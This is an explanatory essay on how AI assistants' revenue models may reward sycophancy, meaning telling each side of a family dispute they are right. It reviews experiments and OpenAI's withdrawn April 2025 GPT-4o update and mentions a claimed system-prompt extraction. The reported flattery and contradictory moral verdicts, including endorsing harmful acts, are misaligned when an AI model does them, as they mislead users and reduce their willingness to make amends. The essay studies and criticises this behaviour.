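# How AI companies' revenue models affect their incentive to agree with each user

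## How AI assistants earn money and why agreement could pay

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer requests in ordinary language. Each uses a large language model, a system that a developer trains on huge amounts of text and then adjusts to make its answers useful. People use assistants for work and for personal questions, such as whether they treated a friend badly or what they owe a relative.

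An AI assistant's revenue model determines who pays for it and by what unit, such as a month, an ad, a contract or a token (a short chunk of text, used to measure what an AI model reads and writes). Researchers have found that many AI models are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with, flatter or support the user more than the facts or good judgment warrant. Developers may gain more from sycophancy under some revenue models than under others, and the gain is hardest to see when the user asks a moral question.

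### The siblings

Suppose a sister and a brother quarrel over how to split the $3,000 monthly cost of their mother's care. The sister lives nearby, spends her weekends looking after their mother, and thinks her brother should pay most of the bill. The brother has young children and a mortgage and thinks they should split it evenly. Each describes the quarrel to the same assistant, without seeing the other's conversation, and asks who is right. The assistant tells the sister that her unpaid hours are already a contribution and that her brother is taking advantage of her. It tells the brother that an even split is fair and that nobody made his sister take on the extra work.

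This is per-user moral agreement, which means telling each user that their own moral view or conduct is right, even when users disagree with each other. It differs from taking sides. An assistant that always favoured the person doing the caring would please the sister and annoy the brother, but its answers would be consistent. It also differs from mirroring, the wider habit of adapting tone, opinions and values to match those the user has shown. An assistant could copy the brother's clipped style and still tell him to pay more.

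Agreeing with a user's factual error is different, because the user can later discover the error. If the brother believes that he can deduct the whole care bill from his taxes, and the assistant agrees, the tax office will eventually correct him. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) drew a similar distinction. Earlier tests of sycophancy worked only where a user stated a belief that a tester could check, such as that Nice is the capital of France, and requests for personal advice have no correct answer to check against. In one of the paper's examples, a visitor to a park without bins left bags of trash on a tree branch and asked whether that was wrong. A human commenter said yes, because visitors should take their trash home if there are no bins. OpenAI's GPT-4o commended the visitor's intention to clean up. A user who catches an assistant in a factual error has a reason to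 trust it less, but the siblings get no such reason unless they compare the answers they received.

Researchers can still measure the behaviour without deciding who is right, by checking whether a model's verdicts contradict each other. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault, and used two versions of each, one from each side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks about the same evening. The model had to give a one-word verdict on each version. In tests of the consumer apps in May 2026, Gemini 3 Flash absolved both sides in about 21% of conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38%, DeepSeek in 43% and ChatGPT-5.3 in 45%. These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat, because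 the models had no way to answer that nobody was at fault, which is the sensible answer in some family quarrels.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent evaluations of conduct with their replies to the person concerned. Verdicts in the replies shifted toward agreement or toward taking no stance, so the agreement does not simply reflect a lenient standard that a model applies to everyone.

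### Who pays, and what an extra hour is worth

Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan, Go, costs $8 in the United States, the standard plans of the big assistants cost around $20, and the plans for heavy users run to $200. Once the user has paid, an extra hour of use brings in no more money and uses computing power that the company must pay for. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran long coding tasks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans until it hit their limits, as TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) describes. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, a $200 Claude plan allowed up to $8,000 of use a month and a $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000. Both figures use the prices that the companies charge software developers, and DSHR's Blog (2026) cautions that such figures do not give the real cost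 of generating the tokens. An evening's conversation about a family quarrel costs the company far less than a month of automated coding, but it still adds to the company's costs without adding revenue.

This is partly why many people regard subscriptions as the healthy option. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) argued that because users pay a monthly fee, developers design assistants to be as useful as possible, and that advertising would put this at risk. The claim about fees is too hasty, because a subscription rewards whatever makes people renew, which may be usefulness or may be the sister's sense that the assistant understands her better than her brother does.

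Advertisers, rather than users, pay for an assistant that carries ads. They may pay each time an ad appears, for each click, or for a result such as a purchase. OpenAI added bidding per click to ChatGPT during its first year of advertising. With per-click pricing, an extra hour of use makes money only if it brings enough clicks to cover the cost of computing. OpenAI's announcement of its ads, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), ruled them out near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. A conversation about a sick mother might therefore carry no ads. Agreeing with the siblings would then earn money only later, if at all, when they came back to plan a holiday or choose a phone.

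Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend, partner or character. Users usually pay by the month, and some apps also sell extras such as longer conversations, voice calls or virtual gifts. Under a flat fee, an extra hour of conversation costs the developer money, as with any subscription, but an extra hour can bring in money if the app charges for extras. Unlike users of other assistants, companion app users are buying the time together itself, so a developer can hardly treat long conversations as a side effect.

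Under a business contract, the developer is paid by a deployer, a business that buys access to a model and offers it to its own staff or customers. Some deployers pay a fixed price per employee, so extra use costs the developer money. Others pay for what they use, typically per token, through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model). Extra use then earns the developer money if the price exceeds the cost. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts business customers at roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue and notes that income rises as customers use more tokens per task. The siblings might encounter such a product in a benefits portal run by the sister's employer. The employer pays for her conversation, so whether she felt supported affects the developer only to the extent that the employer cares about it.

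Buyers also see how much they are charged, which makes revenue from extra tokens less secure than it looks, particularly if the tokens are spent on unrequested praise. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that one company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, and quoted an executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

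Most large developers mix these arrangements. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and usage-based APIs as parts of one business. It puts ads at an annualized run rate of $1 billion, which is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months. A single customer can fall under two revenue models, since people on the Go plan pay a fee and also see ads. Because closely related AI models often serve all these customers, a training decision that suits one source of revenue can change what other customers receive.

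### From a revenue goal to a model's behaviour

A series of steps that each look reasonable can lead an assistant to tell each sibling that they are right, even if no developer decided that it should.

Subscription revenue responds slowly to changes in a product, so a company that wants more of it may track a metric it can read within days or weeks. One option is engagement, which is how much and how often people use the product, measured by time, messages or visits. Another is retention, the share of users who come back or keep paying after a given period. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get done what they came to do, and it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. The same post links usefulness to long-term subscribing and adds that less time in the product is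 often a sign of success. Return visits are a better measure than raw hours, but they do not show why someone returned. A user who comes back because the assistant helped her draft a fair proposal counts the same as one who comes back to hear again that her brother is selfish.

The metric then affects the model at two points, training and release. In training, it affects the reward signal, the score that the model is trained to raise. If the score includes users' thumbs-up ratings, and the siblings tend to press thumbs-up when the assistant takes their side, training will make such answers more common. The metric also affects which version the company releases. In an A/B test, the company gives different versions of the product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. Suppose version A tells each sibling they are right and version B asks how many hours the other one puts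 in. If more of version A's users return the following week, A looks like the better product, and the people who approve it may not have read any conversations about family quarrels.

Both points mattered in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update four days after releasing it. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and it released the update because user tests were positive, although expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The chain also depends on users liking agreement, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that they do.

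Training on users' preferences may not be the main source of agreement, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate written example answers, but before they were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after the preference stage. That stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These were small research models that nobody had tuned to bring customers back to an app, so the result does not rule out an effect from commercial feedback. It does show that an assistant can become sycophantic without a revenue goal. The revenue incentive may matter most when developers decide whether to reduce agreement that is already present, because doing so takes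 effort and could lower revenue if users return for it.

How often a model absolves both sides of a conflict also depends on the product around it. Klem and Peters put the same conflicts to the same models through the API, which largely lacks the extra instructions that companies build into their consumer apps. ChatGPT-5.3 absolved both sides in about 20% of conflicts through the API and 45% in the app, and Claude did so in 22% and 38%. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, with 82% through the API and 43% in the app, so the results don't show that companies generally make their consumer products more agreeable than their business products. Klem and Peters could not establish which feature caused any of the differences.

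An incentive can also exist without anyone acting on it. In its January 2026 principles, OpenAI promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and to put user trust before revenue. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Delaware law requires the company, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Such promises and legal forms may or may not hold under pressure. Either way, a developer's revenue model is poor evidence of how its assistant behaves, because Claude, whose developer earns most of its money from businesses, absolved both sides more often than the Gemini app from Google, the largest seller of online advertising.

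### What slightly more agreement is worth

A simple sum makes the incentive easier to examine. Imagine that a developer can release a version of its assistant that agrees with users slightly more often than the present one. The gain from doing so is

Gain = (ΔR × V) + ΔU × (r − c) + G − L

ΔR is the change in the number of users who stay, and V is what a retained user is worth after the normal cost of serving them. ΔU is the extra use, in hours, by people who would have stayed anyway. Each hour of that use brings in revenue r and costs c. G is the income from extra upgrades to more expensive plans. L is the expected loss from users who come to distrust the assistant and leave, from lawsuits, and from business buyers who take their contracts elsewhere. For example, a 1% chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit adds $200,000 to L.

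The incentive would be to agree with each user separately, because ΔR adds up individual decisions to stay or leave. An assistant that sided with the sister might keep her and lose her brother, with no net change, while one that agrees with both may keep both. Its contradictory answers cost the developer nothing unless the siblings discover them, in which case the cost is counted in L.

All the figures below are invented to show how the terms behave. In each case, the developer has one million users, and an hour of use costs 10 cents to serve. The more agreeable version adds two hours of use per user over a year and, except under the business contract, keeps an extra 1% of users, or 10,000 people.

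If each retained subscriber is worth $100, retention brings in $1 million. Upgrades add another $100,000. The two million extra hours bring in no revenue and cost $200,000, and expected losses are $400,000, which leaves a gain of $500,000.

With advertising, a retained user is worth less, say $10, so retention brings in only $100,000. But each extra hour of use earns 25 cents in ads, or 15 cents after costs, so extra use becomes a gain of $300,000. Some free users move to a paid plan, which adds another $100,000. Losses from users who leave are lower, at $200,000, because each user is worth less. The net gain is $300,000.

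A companion app might again earn $100 from each retained user, and also sell extras worth 30 cents per hour of use. Agreeing with users would then bring in $1 million from retention, $400,000 from extra use and $200,000 from upgrades. Expected losses, mainly from lawsuits, are set at $800,000 because the app's customers may be lonelier and more attached than most. The net gain is $800,000.

Under a usage-based business contract, the million users are employees of the deployers, who pay the developer 40 cents per hour of use. Extra use earns the developer $600,000 after costs. The retention term is zero because employees who want to keep using the assistant don't decide whether the contract is renewed. The upgrade term is also zero. But if the contracts are worth $100 million in total and the developer loses 1% of that business because the assistant approved bad plans or ran up the bill, it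 loses $1 million and ends up $400,000 worse off.

| Revenue model (invented figures, $ million) | Retention | Extra use | Upgrades | Expected losses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription, flat fee | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Advertising | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Companionship, with paid extras | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Business contract, billed by use | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

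The signs are more informative than the order of the totals, which means nothing because other inputs would change it. Extra use is a cost under a flat fee and a source of income when someone pays by the unit, but different conditions can reverse the sign within one revenue model. If all the extra hours in the advertising case were in conversations where ads aren't allowed, the use term would drop from a gain of $300,000 to a cost of $200,000, and the total would become a loss of $200,000. If the companion app sold no extras, its gain would shrink to $200,000. If the business paid per employee, the one positive term in the last row would become negative.

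The cost of extra use also does less to discourage subscription developers from making an assistant more agreeable than it first appears. With these figures, the subscription developer would still break even if the more agreeable version added seven hours of use per user, because the revenue from better retention would cover the extra computing. This may not hold when the extra use consists of long automated coding jobs, which can cost far more than 10 cents an hour.

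The effect on retention could turn negative if enough users noticed that the assistant agrees with everyone and stopped asking it. L is the hardest term to estimate. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that its ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But distrust of ads can appear as soon as the ads do, whereas the siblings may take a year to find out what the assistant told each of them. An A/B test that runs for a few weeks will therefore record most of the revenue from agreement but very little of the later loss.

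## Do users reward an assistant that agrees with them?

In the hypothetical calculation above, the more agreeable assistant kept an extra 1% of its users, and under a subscription that 1% brought in most of the revenue. Companies rarely publish the real figure, so outside researchers have to estimate it by asking people in experiments how much they liked an assistant and whether they would use it again. Two large studies have done this, and their results seem to conflict.

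### Approval compared with disapproval

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in Science in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than humans. That average covers general requests for advice and posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault (Stanford University, 2026). The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one, so the human rate was zero by design.

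The models sided with the writer on 51% of those Reddit posts. The team also collected 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, including one from a person who considered pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it. The models endorsed 47% of these acts. The rates for general advice and harmful acts count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and the typical model took a clear position on fewer than a third of the requests. Nearly all the models still exceeded the human rate under other ways of counting.

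To test how people respond to such endorsement, the team ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts. The forum had faulted these writers, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had excused them. Each participant read one reply that either excused or faulted the writer.

The third experiment used real conflicts. The researchers looked for people who had been through something very similar to one of four situations, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. Each of the 800 participants then discussed their own conflict with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

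Participants who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, 25% higher than the other group. They were 10% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for feeling in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to make amends. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and they apologized or admitted fault in 75% of those written after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

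The approving version also did better on measures a developer would care about. In the live chats, participants rated its answers 9% higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. They did not seem to notice that it was taking their side. In an early version of the paper, 7% of participants' written comments described the approving model as objective or unbiased, against 8% for the disapproving one. If users can't tell agreement from impartial advice, few will leave because the assistant agrees with them, and the expected loss L in the formula stays small.

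These results suggest that ΔR, the change in the number of users who stay, is positive. They don't show how large it is, because a 13% higher average on a seven-point scale does not mean that 13% more people come back. The study also used a comparison assistant that no developer is likely to sell, one that treats every user's behaviour as unacceptable. It had no neutral version because, the researchers explain, people often read neutral replies as quiet approval.

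They also had commercial models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, continue the same conversations, and these models endorsed participants' actions about as often as the approving version did. The experiment is therefore best read as an estimate of what a developer would lose by replacing its present assistant with a constantly disapproving one. It does not test whether a developer would benefit from making its assistant even more agreeable.

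### More agreement than users already get

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made that comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They recruited about 1,500 people and gave each person ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists had used before. Participants estimated a tax bill, for example, or divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. Some decisions were moral, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser.

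After reading about a decision, participants clicked a button to show which way they were leaning. For some decisions, chosen at random, they then made their choice without any chat. For others, they first talked for up to four minutes with either a baseline chatbot, designed to resemble ChatGPT, or a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots had the same hidden instructions, except that the more sycophantic one had an extra sentence telling it to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

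About 62% of the considerations the baseline chatbot raised supported the user's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Talking to the baseline chatbot still moved people away from their initial leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely choices normally vary). The baseline chatbot narrowed it by about 0.22, or roughly a fifth, and the effect was no weaker for moral decisions. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chat.

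Few experts expected this result. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% thought a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline chatbot's flattery mattered less than its information, since more than a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning. When a decision had a correct answer, people also made smaller errors after talking to the baseline chatbot.

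Users could welcome or resent such corrections, so participants' answers to the study's questions about the chatbots themselves are better evidence about revenue. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been on five-point scales. They also chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, knowing that their choice might take effect. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. Across all conversations, participants chose to keep the same chatbot 65% of the time on average. They chose to keep the more sycophantic version 1.5 percentage points less often, although that difference could be due to chance.

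These penalties are tiny, but nothing in these results suggests that extra agreement wins users. A better model had a much larger effect. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, which participants rated 0.18 points more useful and were over 5 percentage points more likely to keep.

For a developer deciding whether to make its assistant agree more with users, this puts ΔR at about zero or slightly below. Without the $1 million from retention, and with everything else unchanged, the hypothetical subscription business would lose $500,000 instead of gaining $500,000.

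Participants could also say whether they wanted to use one of their conversations on the current decision or save it for a later one. They wanted the chatbot less often for moral decisions and more often for decisions that were complex or had a correct answer. If people ration real assistants in the same way, agreement on moral questions affects only a small part of why they return. But giving money to a stranger is very different from a quarrel about a mother's care, and people may want help with a quarrel much more.

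Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each of the 30 decisions, to 54 other models from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. Every model gave, on average, more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as its more sycophantic version. Newer models were slightly more sycophantic than those from early 2024, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. At that pace, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic version.

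If extra agreement reliably kept customers, competition should have raised this level, but by spring 2026 it had not clearly done so. The evidence is weaker for consumer apps than for the underlying models. The researchers tested the 54 models through APIs, using their own hidden instructions. They also collected replies from ChatGPT itself, but the comparison leaves out whatever other companies add to their apps. Klem and Peters found that such additions can change a model's verdicts considerably.

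### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. A third study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), included a neutral chatbot, made by removing validating language from GPT-4o's replies. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people each had a single conversation with either the neutral or a sycophantic version about a conflict with another person. Those who used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. This suggests that some of the effect on people's judgment in the Stanford experiments came from the disapproving chatbot, which may have made its users doubt themselves.

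The preference for agreement held up better. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Of these people, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer that made its sycophantic chatbot neutral could therefore lose some users even if the advice stayed just as good.

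Personal stakes differed as well. In the economic decisions, participants' "view" was a button they had clicked moments earlier, and in about 86% of conversations they sent the prepared opening message unchanged. Many of the decisions also paid a bonus for a good answer, which gave participants a reason to welcome correction. The sister gets no bonus for conceding that her brother has a point, and after years of resentment she is attached to her version of events. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy may have stronger effects where a person's identity or self-image is involved, and they cite the Stanford findings as a sign of this. Their results are the better guide for someone who asks an assistant about a tax bill, but the experiments on personal conflicts are closer to the siblings' situation.

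The hardest difference to account for is time, because a subscription depends on months of use and both studies collected their answers within a single session. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to ordinary use. Their study had 1,364 participants, including a group without a chatbot, and the others discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot in 12 conversations over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version did not appear to tire of it. They felt more understood than users of the neutral version from the start, and the gap widened over time. By the end, they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version, though they spent as much time with other people.

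Yet people dropped out at similar rates whichever chatbot they had, about 16% overall. Dropout is the closest measure to a cancellation rate in these studies, and it shows no advantage for agreement. It is a weak test because participants received a $10 bonus for completing every session, whereas subscribers pay to continue. Like a short A/B test, the study may also have ended before users could discover that the assistant agrees with everyone.

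### A preferred level of agreement

The findings fit together if users have a preferred level of agreement. Economists call this a bliss point, the amount beyond which more of something makes a person less satisfied. Below that level, users find an assistant cold or hostile, and extra agreement makes them more likely to return. Near it, small changes hardly matter. Above it, agreement starts to seem fake or useless, and more drives them away. The Stanford team compared a version far below this level with one close to what companies already sell. Conlon and Schwardmann started from roughly the commercial level and went higher. They suggest that existing models may already be near the preferred level.

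Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the idea more directly with four versions of one OpenAI model. The baseline had no special instructions, an "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. In one experiment, 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

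The objective version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and participants also trusted it less and found it less respectful. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline on any of these measures. People exchanged about the same number of messages with every version, so extra agreement did not increase engagement either.

Naveed and Fain also gave the four versions 1,591 conflicts, each told once from each side. The strongly sycophantic version absolved both people in 63% of them, compared with 25% for the baseline and 19% for the objective version. Users did not detectably reward the strongly sycophantic version for agreeing more than the baseline. However, the people who gave the ratings had discussed public policy rather than their own conflicts, and with around 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed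 a small gain.

The objective version absolved both sides only slightly less often than the baseline did, yet its satisfaction score was much lower. On a separate set of personal questions, it validated users' feelings or views in about 50% of replies, compared with 78% for the baseline. Users may have missed the warmth more than the favourable verdicts. If so, a developer could stop its assistant from telling both siblings that they are right and lose few customers, as long as the assistant still sounded sympathetic. This is a guess, because Naveed and Fain could not separate agreement from tone.

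The preferred level also varies between people, and for the same person from day to day. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. Some users were tired of being praised before every answer and wanted it to just reply. Others, who were isolated or dealing with trauma, sought affirmation. A few had tested the assistant by asking about their own work while pretending to be someone else, which is close to what the siblings would have to do to catch it. People who post about flattery have already noticed it, so these discussions can't show how common either reaction is.

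This variation gives developers a reason to adjust how much an assistant agrees with each user, since a single default level will seem cold to some people and fawning to others. An assistant that remembers past conversations, or lets people choose its personality, could get closer to the level each person likes. Retention might then rise even if the average amount of agreement stayed the same. None of these experiments tested that possibility, because each version of the assistant had the same instructions for every participant who used it.

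Suppose that the invented subscription business gives its assistant one default level of agreement, and that its users already prefer that level. Adding agreement would bring in no extra subscribers and, as before, lose the business $500,000. Cutting agreement enough to lose 1% of its users would cost it $1 million in retention and $100,000 in upgrades but save $200,000 in computing and $400,000 in expected losses, leaving it $500,000 worse off as well. The two losses match only because of the figures chosen, but a developer in this position has little reason to make its assistant more agreeable and a good reason not to make it much less so. Revenue would then preserve the agreement that models already show, including any that they acquired before anyone trained them on users' ratings.

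The people questioned in these experiments were all chatbot users, not people who buy an assistant for others. An employer may value corrections that its staff find irritating. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced people's errors less than the baseline did, although the difference was not always statistically clear. An employer that measured such errors would have a reason to prefer less agreement than its employees would choose.

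## ChatGPT's April 2025 update, chosen on return visits before there were ads

In spring 2025, ChatGPT had no ads. OpenAI earned its money from subscriptions and sales to businesses, and it offered a free version partly to win subscribers. That April it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI and its employees have described how the company chose the update, which makes it an unusually well-documented example of how a company without ads can come to prefer a more agreeable assistant.

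### How the update won its test

In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues cared about impressive research and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure.

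For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They wanted gains in science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety went into A/B tests with some of ChatGPT's users. Such tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers of one candidate, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

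The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a vibe check. Experienced staff talk to a new model and judge whether it behaves as it should. A member of the team said HH felt off. It pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. If the employees are right, managers overrode a warning about the problem that later embarrassed them. In both accounts, though, the good results from users decided the matter.

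OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Over the weekend, people posted absurd examples of its praise, and late on Sunday the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Some of the examples concerned moral choices, and Gerken described several for the BBC in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. One user claimed to have diverted a trolley to save a toaster, killing several animals, and ChatGPT praised the user for prioritizing what mattered most to them in the moment. It praised another user for getting angry at someone who had asked for directions. A third asked whether they were among the most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realized, according to To Vima's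 *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal story from February 2026.

The toaster reply is close to per-user moral agreement, since ChatGPT justified the choice by the user's own priorities and could have justified the opposite choice the same way. But people picked these examples because they were ridiculous. Nobody seems to have given HH both sides of a large set of ordinary quarrels, so it is unknown how often it would have told both people they were right.

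### What went wrong in training

OpenAI's technical explanation concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals. Each answer's score combines several signals, which cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

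OpenAI believes the update's changes, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The sister asks about her mother's care, and the model writes two answers, one that takes her side and one that asks what her brother can afford. The primary signal scores them 0.5 and 0.7, while the user-rating signal scores them 0.9 and 0.5. If ratings count for 20%, the answer about her brother's finances scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.58. If they count for 40%, the answer that takes her side scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.62. The same change would favour taking the brother's side when he asks. The engineers would only have given more weight to a signal that is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually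 means that something went wrong.

Memory may have added to the effect. The update also changed how ChatGPT uses what it remembers about a person, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. An assistant that remembers months of the sister's complaints has more to draw on when telling her what she wants to hear.

The hidden instructions may also have contributed to the sycophancy. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, a Fortune article, Goldman (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them before and after the rollback. The earlier instructions were to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and to try to match the user's "vibe". The later ones were to be warm and honest and to avoid sycophantic flattery. If the extracted text is genuine, OpenAI had told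 the model to mirror its users, at least in style.

None of OpenAI's standard pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its own rules required the model to avoid it. Its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not used in release decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Without such a test, OpenAI's managers had to weigh favourable numbers against a few colleagues' impressions.

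Users' ratings helped train HH, and their return visits helped it win the A/B test. The test couldn't show why people came back, because HH differed from the existing version in several ways. OpenAI also hasn't published the size of HH's advantage. The case therefore gives no figure for ΔR, the number of extra users that agreement alone would keep. To isolate ΔR, a researcher would have to train models that differ only in what the training rewards.

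In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This would help if users grew tired of flattery, but the participants Ibrahim and colleagues followed for three weeks did not. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period could therefore reward the same behaviour.

### A less agreeable model and the customers who objected

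The rollback did not remove the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a version from late March that employees called GG, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already said the last couple of updates made the model too sycophantic. An older version would have been safer in this respect, but the company did not want to give up GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was ChatGPT's default through the spring and into the summer.

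In its statement of 4 August, OpenAI kept return visits as a measure, but also said it had changed how it used feedback and was trying to measure whether ChatGPT was useful over the long term. It announced a new approach to personal dilemmas, in which ChatGPT should respond to a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" by asking questions and helping the user weigh the pros and cons, instead of answering yes or no. With the siblings, this would stop the assistant from telling each of them that they were right, though each might still feel supported if they took its neutrality for quiet approval.

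GPT-5 followed three days later. This time, OpenAI trained directly against sycophancy by scoring the model's answers for it and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI was thus willing to sharply reduce agreement with the users whose fees it depended on.

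The company measured these figures itself. They cover all kinds of conversation, so they may be a poor guide to how ChatGPT handles moral quarrels. When Klem and Peters tested the ChatGPT app in May 2026, it still often absolved both sides of a conflict. Without the same test on GPT-4o, nobody can tell whether it did so less often than before.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from most customers' menus when it launched GPT-5. This caused the largest user backlash in the company's history, according to Platformer, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. Turley discussed the reversal that month in Heath's interview for The Verge, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. He said he had not expected people to feel so strongly about one model's personality. Usage was still growing, but he wanted to serve devoted users as well as average ones, and he thought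 decisions driven by very short-term metrics usually ruin a product.

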